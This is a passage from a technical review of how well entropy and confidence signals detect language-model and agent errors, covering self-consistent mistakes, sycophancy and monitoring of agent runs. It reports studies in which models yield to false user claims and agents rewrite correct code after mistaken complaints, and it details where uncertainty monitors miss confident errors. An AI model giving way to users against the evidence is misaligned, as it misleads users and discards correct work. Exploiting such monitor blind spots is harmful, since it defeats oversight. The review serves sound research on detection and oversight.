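because a zero-entropy failure ties with the zero-entropy successes and ranks below the rest. With q at 0.3 and s at 0.6, the limit is 0.79. Exact zeros are common with semantic entropy, since ten matching samples are enough to produce one. Token entropy is rarely exactly zero, but a team faces much the same limit if many failures score as low as typical successes.

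Gorbett and Jana describe a model's own uncertainty signals as blind to confident errors "by construction". That is true, but the usefulness of entropy depends on how common those errors are. In their own tests, the token entropy of Llama-3-8B still detected wrong answers on TriviaQA with an AUROC of 0.86.

### How common these errors are

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, drew 15 samples per question at a temperature of 0.5. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the model's wrong default answer. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. For self-consistent errors q is 1, so the formula above limits the AUROC to s/2, which is at most 0.5. The few slightly higher values may come from noise in grouping the samples by meaning.

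Other signals from the same model did better. Token probabilities scored 0.46 to 0.63 on the self-consistent errors, and probes trained and tested on the same dataset scored 0.75 to 0.86. So the hidden states contain some information about these errors, although the probes also did worse on them than on other errors.

Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. Suppose a small model makes 30 inconsistent and 10 self-consistent errors, and a larger one makes 10 of each. The larger model makes half as many errors, but semantic entropy can catch at most 50% of them, compared with at most 75% of the small model's.

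Newer models also repeat their mistakes. In *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026), Qwen3.8-Flash-Next chose the same answer in all eight presentations for 46% of questions, and 18% of those unanimous answers were wrong. GLM-5.3-Flash was unanimous on 35% of questions, and about the same share of its unanimous answers were wrong.

### Certain and wrong despite knowing the answer

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for cases where a model is certain of a wrong answer even though it can give the right one. Such errors are more surprising than certainty about something the model never learned. The researchers counted an answer as known if the model gave it in all six attempts at a question, one choosing the most likely token at each step and five sampled at a temperature of 0.5. They then asked the question again in a different setting, such as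 a message from a child with a school project, and kept the cases where the model now answered wrongly.

They measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the first token of the answer, the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely first tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they took equal numbers of right and wrong answers and chose the threshold that minimised the total of wrong answers classed as certain and right answers classed as uncertain. Even with this threshold, 10% to 40% of the wrong answers counted as certain. A stricter threshold would catch more errors but would also flag more right answers, so this isn't a hard limit like the zero-entropy ceiling.

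Instruction tuning made this problem worse, as it did for some models writing code. About 20% of Mistral-7B's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9.

These errors weren't just random noise. For Mistral on TriviaQA, the sets of certain errors in two different settings overlapped by 28%, compared with 5% for random sets of errors of the same size. (The overlap is the number of questions in both sets divided by the number in either.)

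In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with more natural prompts, keeping the same certainty measures and threshold rule. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B gave the polar bear as Greenland's national animal when asked plainly, but the Arctic fox when also asked for truthful and "meticulously accurate" responses.

They also tested whether the models really knew the answers by shifting the hidden states in the direction that separated right answers from wrong ones, which should help only if the model has the right answer. This corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on supposedly known answers, compared with 5% to 7% of the errors on unknown ones.

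In *HACK*, high-certainty cases made up 9% to 43% of the errors that models made despite knowing the answer, depending on the model, dataset and measure. Llama-3.1-8B answered 66% of the TriviaQA questions correctly in all six attempts, but with natural prompts it then got about 5% of those wrong, or 3.4% of all questions. It never answered another 31% of the questions correctly, so errors despite knowledge were only about a tenth of all its errors, and high-certainty ones would be roughly 1% to 4% of all its errors.

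The 9–43% figure doesn't show that confident errors are rare, because it leaves out confident errors made without knowledge, which *HACK* defines as a separate category. On TriviaQA, far more of Llama's errors came from missing knowledge than occurred despite it. The study shows that a model can make confident errors even when it has the knowledge to answer correctly, but it doesn't measure what share of all failures an entropy threshold would miss.

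### Using the raw scores instead

One reply to the argument is that entropy discards useful information. A model computes a raw score, or logit, for each token. The softmax function converts the logits to probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. Two tokens with logits of 10 and 6.1 get probabilities of 98% and 2%, and so do two tokens with logits of 20 and 16.1. Both pairs have the same entropy, although the second pair's logits are much higher.

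Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Semantic Energy* that the level of the logits shows how well training covered a topic. They sample several answers and group them by meaning, as in semantic entropy. They average the logits of the tokens in each answer, add up the averages within each group, divide by the total number of samples and reverse the sign. A higher result means more uncertainty.

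The table covers only the questions for which every sample had the same meaning, so semantic entropy was zero and its AUROC was 0.5.

| Model | Questions | Unanimous answers that were wrong | AUROC of Semantic Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | CSQA (Chinese) | 44% | 0.667 |
| Qwen3-8B | TriviaQA | 25% | 0.621 |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B | CSQA (Chinese) | 23% | 0.589 |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B | TriviaQA | 14% | 0.658 |

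Across all questions, Semantic Energy raised the AUROC by 0.03 to 0.06, to between 0.748 and 0.810. The logits help, but an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.67 on unanimous answers still leaves many of the errors mixed in with right answers.

Some of the gain may not come from the level of the logits. The only rival method in the comparison was semantic entropy, which can't rank these questions because the answers to each one all agree. Ordinary token probabilities still vary in that case. They reached 0.46 to 0.63 on self-consistent errors in Tan and colleagues' tests, which used different models and partly different questions. A direct comparison with token probabilities would show how much the raw logits add.

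The method also has a theoretical weakness, which Ma, Pan and colleagues partly acknowledge. The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the loss. The level of the logits therefore depends on how training started and what other constraints applied, and it may mean different things in different models. A model can also give the same logits to a right answer and a wrong one, so the original argument still holds in a modified form.

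### Committing to an early mistake

Tan and colleagues suggest that self-consistent errors may come from misconceptions in the training data or from biases that later training introduces, but they didn't test either idea. Another possible cause is the model's own earlier output. Once a model has written something false, it continues from that statement, and a fluent continuation can be easy to predict.

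Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, studied how errors snowball in long factual answers from Qwen3 models. A Claude model with web search checked each claim. An unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one in the 0.6-billion-parameter model, and 1.71 times as likely in the 8-billion-parameter model.

Chakrabarti also compared each model's probabilities with those of a larger Qwen3 model. Entropy and disagreement with the larger model both jumped at the first unsupported claim. Entropy then fell by half within one token, while disagreement took three to five tokens. A monitor that tracks token entropy would therefore provide only a brief warning.

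Chakrabarti tested semantic entropy by comparing the first unsupported claim in a chain with the unsupported claims that directly followed it. Across the four models tested, average semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on the later claims. It fell from 0.365 to 0.264 nats in the smallest model and from 0.255 to 0.167 nats in the 8-billion-parameter model. The later claims outnumbered the first ones by nearly four to one overall, but by only about two to one in the largest model.

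A drop of about a third weakens the signal but doesn't eliminate it, although Chakrabarti describes this as semantic entropy going blind. The comparison also covers only unsupported claims. If semantic entropy falls by as much on true claims later in an answer, it could rank unsupported claims above true ones as well as before. Chakrabarti doesn't report an AUROC and leaves a direct comparison of detectors for later work.

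The theoretical argument that single-model entropy can't detect these errors has a similar gap. Chakrabarti splits the squared disagreement between the two models into a squared average and a variance, and points out that the variance depends on the larger model's probabilities, which aren't available from the smaller model. But the smaller model's entropy could still correlate with the variance, and the two did rise together at the first unsupported claim.

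The study excludes code and reasoning, so it offers only suggestive evidence about agents. A coding agent that misidentifies a bug early might write the rest of its patch with little uncertainty. But unlike a model writing a biography, the agent also runs commands, and an error message can interrupt the chain of errors.

### Training that sharpens the distribution

Developers commonly train models for mathematics and code using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts problems whose answers software can check, and training makes the successful outputs more likely. This training can lower the model's entropy even when its output is wrong.

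In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with GRPO, a widely used method that rewards each attempt relative to other attempts at the same problem. On a set of competition problems, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance of its confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. Calibration error, counted only where confidence exceeded accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. A confidence threshold therefore has less variation to use in separating correct answers from errors.

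They offer a proof that maximising this reward puts all the probability on a single correct output. The proof overstates the point, because any mixture of correct outputs also earns the full reward, so the reward allows this collapse but doesn't require it. Still, the reward doesn't favour spreading probability over several outputs, and a model that has become nearly certain on its training problems may stay nearly certain on similar problems that it gets wrong.

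*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao et al., 2025) compared the token probabilities of right and wrong answers. Before GRPO training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B generally gave higher token probabilities to its right answers. Training raised the probabilities of both and narrowed the gap between them. A small reward for entropy reduced this effect, and a small penalty on entropy made it worse.

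How much entropy a model loses as it improves depends partly on how developers train it. *No Free Lunch* (2025) reports a formula that Cui and colleagues found in training runs, R = −a exp(H) + b, where R is performance and H is entropy. If a is positive, performance peaks at b − a when entropy reaches zero, and every remaining failure would then be a zero-entropy failure. But Jin and colleagues kept entropy near its starting level throughout training, and accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition ended up higher than without this control. A fall in entropy isn't always harmful. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) notes that it can mean the model has dropped errors, redundant wording or useful alternative solutions, and that the overall figure doesn't distinguish between these.

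Written reasoning makes a model's wrong answers match more often, even when its weights stay the same. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models on five benchmarks with reasoning switched on and off, sampling each problem eight times. Althoubi measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match. If five of the eight samples are wrong and four of those agree, that chance is (4 × 3)/(5 × 4), or 0.6.

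Reasoning raised this chance in all ten comparisons, for example from 0.297 to 0.487 for the 32-billion-parameter model on MATH-500. It also made the models more accurate, cutting the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right from 37% to 14% on average. A team that switches reasoning on will probably see fewer failures, but disagreement between samples may catch a smaller share of those that remain.

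Althoubi also found that, in the 8-billion-parameter model, a higher log-probability for the final answer predicted correctness with reasoning off but error with reasoning on. A team would therefore have to validate its threshold separately for each mode.

### Asking a second model

Using a second model avoids this limitation more directly, because its probabilities can differ between a right and a wrong answer even when the first model's distribution looks the same for both. In Gorbett and Jana's tests on MMLU, a multi-subject multiple-choice test, a measure of how improbable the answer was under the second model had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own entropy. When Qwen2.5-7B was used to score OLMo-7B's answers, the AUROC was 0.896, while OLMo's own entropy was at chance (0.503).

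On TriviaQA, however, a second model's surprise detected Llama-3-8B's errors less well than Llama's own entropy did, with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.83 compared with 0.86. A second model seems to help most where the first makes many confident errors.

A second model can help only if it doesn't make the same mistake, and estimates of how often that happens seem to conflict. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard and 42% on another. Random choice among the wrong options would give 33% and 13%, respectively.

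Most of the difference comes from what each study counts. Kim and colleagues leave out the questions that the second model gets right, where its disagreement would reveal the first model's error. The share of the first model's errors that this check misses is the chance that the second model is also wrong, multiplied by the chance that it then gives the same answer. If the second model is wrong on 30% of the first model's errors and gives the same answer on 60% of those, the check misses 18% of the errors. Tan and colleagues also used open-ended questions, which have many more possible wrong answers.

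In Kim and colleagues' data, more accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and a Writer model gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. A checker from another company may therefore still make the same errors as the model it checks.

Some questions have a tempting wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The vote fell short even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions.

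Other shared errors occur because models follow the same convention. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examined six science problems on which four models agreed on an answer marked wrong. Two of the answers were right but in the wrong format. On another problem, all four models gave an energy per mole, while the reference answer gave it per gram. Coding agents could fail together in the same way if a task leaves out a detail that its tests check.

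Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used other models to estimate how attractive each question's wrong answers were, and so how many errors two models would be expected to share. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, pairs of models shared more errors than this estimate predicted. Tieman and Markou also measured how differently the models write by testing how much one model's text helps to compress another's. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, shared error averaged 0.167 among the pairs that wrote most alike and 0.086 among those that wrote most differently.

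A team could use such a measure to choose a checker, but labelled failures from its own work would be a better guide, because Tieman and Markou tested models without tools on questions with fixed answers. Two coding agents that read the same misleading file may share more errors. The three coding models that Kaddour and colleagues tested mostly agreed on forecasts that turned out to be wrong.

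## Sycophancy and confidence under pressure

A misleading statement can also come from the user. Language models often agree with users at the expense of accuracy, which researchers call sycophancy. This is a separate problem for entropy because the model computes its probabilities from text that includes the user's message, so one message can change both the answer and the measured uncertainty.

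In an invented example, a shop's checkout page shows totals that are slightly too high because the code taxes the delivery charge twice. A coding agent, run ten times, edits the tax code in six runs and the rounding function in four, so the semantic entropy over the two repairs is 0.67 nats. The user then wrongly says that the rounding function is broken and asks for a fix. Now all ten runs rewrite the rounding function, so the semantic entropy is zero, but the totals are still wrong. Token entropy is probably low as well, because the user has named the function and rounding code is routine.

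*LLM-as-an-Investigator* (2026) argues that in technical diagnosis, a user's unverified explanation is a possible cause to investigate, not evidence for that cause. The agent in the example skipped the investigation, and its low entropy does not indicate that.

### Before and after the user's message

*THESIS-MoE* (2026) measures the effect of a user's belief on questions with two options. Let s be the logit of the option that agrees with the user minus the logit of the other option. The "belief push" is

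Δ = s(with the user's belief) − s(without it).

A push of zero means the belief made no difference. Suppose s is −2 without the belief and 3 with it, so the push is 5. The probability of the user's option rises from 12% to 95%, while the entropy falls from 0.37 to 0.19 nats. The model has changed its answer and become more certain, even if the user gave no reason for the belief.

Entropy measured before the user makes a claim reflects the model's uncertainty about the task alone, so it might help predict whether the model will give in to the user. Entropy measured after the claim describes the answer the user will receive, but it includes the claim's effect. Often only the second measurement is available. For example, if a bug report blames a particular function in its first line, the only way to get the first measurement is to remove the claim and run the task again.

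### Does earlier entropy predict yielding?

*It's Not Always Sycophancy* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a two-step framework called MUSE. In the first step, a model answers a ten-option multiple-choice question 100 times at a temperature of 1, and the entropy of its answers measures its uncertainty.

In the second step, the researchers cut each question to the correct option and three wrong ones chosen at random. After the model picks one, the researchers offer another option, which is always wrong, and neutrally ask the model to consider it. The model then chooses between its first answer and the new option. The switch rate is the share of questions on which it chooses the new option.

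Guo and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and six open models with 24 to 70 billion parameters. The four task sets covered medical diagnosis, medical treatment, economics and business, with 631 to 921 questions each. For GPT-5.4, they used 300 questions per set and 50 samples per question to save money.

| Task set | Average switch rate, zero entropy | Average switch rate, entropy above zero | GPT-5.4, zero entropy | GPT-5.4, entropy above zero |
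|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 29.0% | 39.6% | 16.6% | 18.1% |
| Treatment | 24.5% | 35.1% | 9.8% | 16.3% |
| Economics | 10.1% | 37.6% | 5.5% | 21.9% |
| Business | 16.2% | 29.9% | 13.9% | 29.9% |

Earlier entropy predicts yielding, but how well depends on the model and the subject. Llama 3.3 70B changed its answer on 7% of the economics questions where it had zero entropy and on 77% of the others. Olmo 3.1 32B changed its answer on about 5% of the business questions, whether or not its entropy was zero.

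GPT-5.4's switch rates imply that questions with zero entropy accounted for roughly 40% of its switches under pressure in the business set and 60% to 70% in the other three sets. By the same calculation, flagging every question with non-zero entropy would predict its switches with an AUROC of only about 0.51 to 0.62. Using the exact entropy values might improve on that, but it can't show which of the zero-entropy questions the model will switch on.

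Guo and colleagues call switching at zero entropy "pure sycophancy", which is probably too strong. They didn't condition on whether the first answer was right, so some of the switches replaced one wrong answer with another and didn't reduce accuracy. Zero entropy across 50 or 100 samples also doesn't rule out an occasional different answer.

Cutting the options to four in the second step can also remove the model's preferred answer. Suppose a model chooses the same wrong option all 100 times. That option has only a one-in-three chance of being among the four. Otherwise the model has to pick an answer it never chose before, and its measured certainty no longer applies. In one case out of nine, the "new" option is the model's original choice, so switching to it would be consistent. The study doesn't report the models' accuracy, so it is hard to tell how much this raises the rates.

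The same problem affects a follow-up test in which the researchers suggested the wrong option the model had chosen most often in the first step. Switch rates rose, even at zero entropy. But for a question the model always gets wrong, this suggestion is the model's earlier answer.

Models also generally switched more often when the researchers attributed the suggestion to an attending physician or a panel of senior economists. On the economics questions, the attribution raised the switch rates of Mistral and Qwen even at zero entropy. GPT-5.4's rate at zero entropy did not rise, but the relationship between its uncertainty and its switching changed. The main results use the neutral wording, so they may understate the effect of an insistent user.

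These rates don't transfer directly to coding agents. The models answered without written reasoning and could only choose between fixed options, whereas an agent can run the code to check a user's claim.

### Confidence after the model has yielded

A model that gives in to pressure can become more confident even as it switches to a wrong answer. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, asked Llama-3.1-8B factual questions and then sent it persuasive messages disputing its answers. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. Across three datasets, calibration error rose by 10 to 20 percentage points after the pressure, because the model's confidence was far above its accuracy. On average, in 23.7% of the conversations where confidence rose, the model had switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

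Sampling several answers after the pressure didn't solve the problem. A score based on agreement between samples also became worse calibrated in eight of the nine model-dataset combinations tested.

Zhang and colleagues got better-calibrated scores when they left out the conversation and measured how probable each later answer was given only the original question. On TriviaQA, this reduced the calibration error for Llama's second answers from 26.4% to 8.1%. A team with access to token probabilities could score an agent's final answer the same way. But if the user supplied a real correction or a new requirement, an answer that rightly follows it could look improbable when the conversation is left out.

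In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) measured ranking as well as calibration for four signals on the same conversations. Qwen2.5-7B answered 195 trivia questions, and a simulated user then disputed each answer and named a wrong alternative. Accuracy fell from 59% to 44%. The table shows how well each signal separated right from wrong answers.

| Signal | AUROC before pressure | AUROC after pressure |
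|---|---|---|
| Token probability of the answer | 0.852 | 0.630 |
| Probe on hidden states | 0.848 | 0.649 |
| P(True) | 0.852 | 0.862 |
| Stated confidence | 0.564 | 0.729 |

Tran didn't measure token entropy or semantic entropy, but expects both to behave like token probability because they draw on the same distribution. P(True), the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether its own answer is true, remained informative under pressure. So pressure doesn't necessarily destroy all the useful information in a model, although this comparison covers only one small model.

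Token probability can rise even when the user makes no new claim. When the user asked Qwen to answer again, its average token-probability score rose by 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. Qwen changed five correct answers to wrong ones and corrected none of its wrong ones. Tran attributes the rise to the model repeating itself fluently. An agent that restates its diagnosis several times might look increasingly certain for the same reason.

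Stating a wrong answer plainly, with no accusation, turned 77 of Qwen's 119 right answers into wrong ones. Objecting with "I think that's wrong", without suggesting another answer, turned 71 of the 119 into wrong ones and corrected only 12 of Qwen's 81 wrong answers.

A model's own earlier answer can also affect its confidence. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) had Gemma 3 12B choose between two latitudes for a city, then gave it advice from a fictitious second model. Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first choice and 32.5% when it could not. Opposing advice lowered its confidence, calculated from logits, by more than the adviser's stated accuracy justified. An agent can usually see its earlier work, so both effects could influence its entropy after a complaint.

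### Correcting the score for what the user said

In *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, the first study of sycophancy and uncertainty estimates, Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2024) tried to correct for the user's influence. They suggested answers to several open models, sometimes adding that the user was about 20% or 80% sure. The models forecast how unfinished conversations would turn out and answered questions that mostly required reasoning.

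Wrong suggestions from users cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 62% to 17% in forecasting and from 58% to 42% in question answering. How confident the user sounded made little difference. In question answering, Llama was right 43% of the time when the user expressed 20% confidence in a wrong suggestion and 40% of the time when the user expressed 80% confidence.

The Brier score based on token probabilities nevertheless improved from 0.286 to 0.186 when every suggestion in the forecasting task was wrong. Sicilia and colleagues explain that the suggestions made the models' errors more uniform and therefore easier to predict. The four models' average accuracy was about 20% in this condition, so always predicting a 20% chance of being correct would have scored roughly 0.16. The better Brier score is therefore not evidence that token probabilities had become more informative.

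The user's stated confidence also affected the estimates. When users were right 80% of the time they said they were "80% sure" and 20% of the time they said "20% sure", confident suggestions improved the Brier score by about 0.01, while hesitant ones worsened it by 0.007 to 0.019.

Their correction, SyRoUP, extends Platt scaling by fitting a separate curve for each kind of user message:

log-odds of a correct answer = (α + aₖ)Z + (β + bₖ).

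Z is the model's raw confidence score, and k indicates whether the user made no suggestion, made one without stating confidence, or made one and claimed to be 20% or 80% sure of it. The same raw score can give different probabilities depending on what the user said.

In forecasting with these well-calibrated users, SyRoUP raised the Brier skill score for token probabilities from −0.006 to 0.050. When users were right half the time whatever confidence they stated, the score reached only 0.002. Much of the gain may therefore come from learning that confident users are usually right, which isn't information about the model's own uncertainty. A company would need to know how reliable its users are to expect a similar benefit.

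Reading the model's explanation is a poor substitute for such a correction. In a small annotation study, only 1.5% of Qwen2's explanations mentioned the user's suggestion.

### Agents that abandon correct work

Sycophancy can do more damage when a model acts on it. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models changed 4% to 11% of their answers when asked "Are you sure?" and 15% to 34% when a user asserted something false. An agent may also rewrite files, so *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) judges agents by whether their correct, finished work survives a false accusation, regardless of what they say in reply.

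*Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) tested whether recording confidence before a complaint makes agents less likely to abandon correct work. In one experiment, five Gemini models judged whether software patches met each of their requirements, then judged them again after a complaint that named no failing case. Stated confidence fell by about the same amount whether or not the requirement was met. A uniform fall preserves the ranking by confidence but can push correct work below a fixed threshold. The strongest models lost more confidence in the requirements that were met, which could also damage the ranking.

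Bui's method has the agent write a private checklist before it reads the user's reply. The checklist contains the main claims the work depends on, a probability for each, and the supporting evidence, such as a passing test. After reading the reply, the agent updates only the claims the reply concerns and changes the work only where a probability falls below 0.5. If the user names no fault and every claim is strong, the agent asks what is wrong.

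In patch review, the share of met requirements that the models wrongly reversed fell from 12.2% to 0.02%. In another test, which used reports and calculations, models without a checklist spoiled 41 of 75 correct drafts after mistaken criticism. They spoiled 34 when they wrote the checklist after reading the criticism, but only 9 when they wrote it before. They still fixed 23 of 25 flawed drafts, compared with 24 without the checklist.

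The method also worked in a coding session on httpx, a Python library for web requests. The agent's code already passed all 153 hidden tests when a simulated user complained vaguely about how it handled cookies. The standard agent rewrote the code and broke three tests. The agent with a checklist cited a passing test, left the code alone and asked which case had failed.

Results across whole coding tasks were more mixed. When it received mistaken criticism during the work, Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 70% of 20 tasks with the checklist and 55% without it. But with the checklist, completion fell from 45% to 20% for 3.5 Flash-Lite, from 20% to 15% for 3.5 Flash and from 45% to 25% for 3.6 Flash. Bui suggests that writing down claims too early can lock in unfinished work.

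In a test on finished patches, 3.8 Flash with the full checklist never reversed correct work after mistaken complaints, compared with a 16.7% reversal rate without it. However, it also made no edit after 10 of 26 valid bug reports, compared with 4 of 24 for the standard agent. More of its patches still passed in the end (26.4% against 13.5%).

Only 25 of Bui's 85 main comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing, including the patch-review result and the higher pass rate for reviewed drafts. All the users were simulated, and their mistaken complaints were usually brief. Bui measured stated confidence rather than token entropy, so it remains untested whether entropy recorded before a complaint would protect correct work as well.

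In long sessions, an earlier complaint can contaminate the reading taken before the next one. In one of Bui's sessions, an agent that had met all six goals kept its work after a generic complaint. In its next checklist, the agent cited that complaint as evidence that the work needed revision. After a second complaint, it rewrote the module, which then met only one of the six goals.

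## Uncertainty over the course of an agent's run

During a run, an agent reads text it did not write, such as user complaints, search results, file contents and error messages. Each can raise or lower the entropy of what the model writes next. A run of forty steps therefore produces forty entropy readings under changing conditions, and someone has to decide which of them matter.

### Tool replies, repaired errors and long averages

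In *Thesis Proposal*, a plan for studying confidence in agents that use tools, Mao (2026) describes how a confidently wrong action can produce a misleading reply, which makes the model look more certain at the next step. Suppose an agent looks up an order but mistypes the number as one that belongs to another customer. The database returns a complete record, and the agent fills in a refund form with very little entropy because it is mostly copying.

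Agents also repair their own errors. A coding agent may edit the wrong function, see a test fail, undo the edit and fix the right function. If entropy was high at the wrong edit, it correctly marked a mistake. But because the run succeeded, a study that labels only whole runs will count it as a false alarm. Most researchers have only whole-run labels. Oh and colleagues surveyed 44 benchmarks for agents and multi-turn conversations and found just four that label every turn.

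Averaging becomes a bigger problem as runs get longer, because agents write a lot of routine text, such as file paths and the fixed syntax of tool calls. Averaging over steps can also hide a brief drop in confidence. Mao illustrates this with two seven-step runs. In the successful run, confidence stays between 0.88 and 0.97. In the failed run, it drops from 0.95 to 0.61 at the fourth step and then recovers, so the average is still 0.88, compared with 0.93 for the successful run. A rule that flags any drop of more than 0.25 between steps would catch the failure. However, a repaired error could produce the same drop, and Mao had not yet tested the method on agents beyond this illustration.

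One long run can also distort an average taken over many runs. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaDiana*, a system for measuring how agents behave, found that tool use made up 61.0% of all steps in one group of 75 failed runs, but all of those tool steps came from a single run. When they calculated tool use as a share of each run's steps and averaged those shares, the figure was 1.3%.

### The τ²-bench pilot

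Oh and colleagues tested three ordinary uncertainty signals on τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. The agent talks to a customer, played by another language model, and can look up or change database records. They ran GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 on retail and telecom tasks and averaged each signal over everything the agent wrote. The table shows how often each agent succeeded and the AUROC of each signal.

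| Model and domain | Success rate | Token entropy | Negative log-probability | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, retail | 50.9% | 0.580 | 0.597 | 0.575 |
| GPT-4.1, telecom | 51.7% | 0.611 | 0.624 | 0.685 |
| Kimi-K2.5, retail | 44.7% | 0.468 | 0.469 | 0.523 |
| Kimi-K2.5, telecom | 96.5% | 0.664 | 0.645 | 0.580 |

The highest entropy score, 0.664 for Kimi on telecom, is also the least reliable, because Kimi failed only four times if it attempted each of the domain's 114 tasks once. Entropy had a statistically significant correlation with failure only for GPT-4.1 on telecom, and that correlation was weak (0.19). For Kimi on retail, where successes and failures were both common, entropy predicted failure slightly worse than guessing.

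Oh and colleagues also plotted average uncertainty over the course of the runs. The curves didn't reliably distinguish successful runs from failed ones, and in telecom, uncertainty fell more sharply near the end of the failed runs. An operator who read falling entropy as a sign of success could therefore have missed failures.

They suggest that a better measure would depend on what the agent does at each turn. For example, one flight-booking agent might ask the customer about layovers, while another chooses a flight by reasoning alone. The second may look more certain even though the first is more likely to book the right flight. In their sketch, a turn that gathers relevant, well-grounded information subtracts from the total uncertainty instead of adding to it. But this requires another system to classify each action. It also requires an estimate of how much information the agent gained,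 which is notoriously hard to calculate.

### Web research: a good signal that arrives late

Li and colleagues ran a much larger test in August 2026, using five open models with 27 billion to one trillion parameters. The agents could search the web and read pages, with up to 80 tool calls per run. They answered 200 questions from BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find online, and 289 from its Chinese counterpart, BrowseComp-zh. They also answered 157 text-only, expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). Each model attempted every question eight times, and a language model compared the final answers with the reference answers.

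The agent gave a confidence score from 0 to 100 at every step. The researchers also calculated four signals from token probabilities, including mean entropy and the entropy of the most uncertain token. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the three benchmarks. The halfway column covers only runs of at least 11 steps.

| Model | Stated confidence, last step | Entropy, last step | Entropy, mean of all steps | Stated confidence, halfway |
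|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.863 | 0.709 | 0.650 | 0.583 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.844 | 0.744 | 0.706 | 0.585 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.838 | 0.770 | 0.721 | 0.594 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.876 | 0.552 | 0.325 | 0.561 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.800 | 0.539 | 0.473 | 0.671 |

Stated confidence at the last step had an average AUROC of about 0.85, far better than in most of the coding results so far. Last-step entropy also did well in some cases, with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 on BrowseComp for the two Qwen models and GLM. For DeepSeek, though, failed runs usually had lower mean entropy than successful ones on all three benchmarks. One possible reason is that failed runs contain more near-identical searches, which are easy to predict. A team that validated mean entropy on GLM and then switched to DeepSeek would be checking the runs more likely to have succeeded.

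Some of the success of last-step confidence probably comes from runs where the agent never found a plausible answer. The agent has good reason to state low confidence in those runs, and doing so is easier than noticing a fault in finished work.

Halfway through a run, no signal had a mean AUROC above 0.60 across the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, and at 90% of the way through, none reached 0.70. Using the lowest confidence so far raised the halfway figure only from 0.60 to 0.62. Classifiers trained on all five signals together did not beat stated confidence alone at any point in the run.

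Suppose an operator flags every run whose confidence is below 90%. At the halfway point, this catches 96% of the runs that will fail, but only 64% of the flagged runs fail, compared with 62% of all runs. At the end, the same threshold catches 76% of the failures, and 88% of the flagged runs fail.

The main confidence prompt asked whether the current step would find useful information, not whether the run would succeed, which might have contributed to the weak early results. But Li and colleagues saw the same pattern with two prompts about reaching the correct final answer, which they tested using Qwen3.5-122B on the two BrowseComp sets. The models were also overconfident throughout. Halfway through, average confidence was 77%, while 31% of the runs went on to succeed.

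### Comparison with semantic entropy

For Qwen3.5-122B and GLM-4.7, the researchers also calculated semantic entropy from how often each final answer appeared across all eight runs of a question. Its AUROC was 0.80 to 0.84 on the two BrowseComp sets, below the 0.85 to 0.92 for last-step confidence. On HLE, its AUROC was higher than that of stated confidence, at 0.783 against 0.763 for Qwen and 0.822 against 0.744 for GLM.

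A second version of semantic entropy, which weights answers by their token probabilities, scored only 0.54 to 0.75. Farquhar and colleagues had found little difference between the two versions on short questions, so token probabilities may reflect an answer's likelihood less accurately after a long search.

Semantic entropy also can only be computed after all eight runs finish, and it gives them all the same score, so it can't be used to warn anyone during a run or to decide which answers to reject.

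### Do changes of direction explain the weak early signal?

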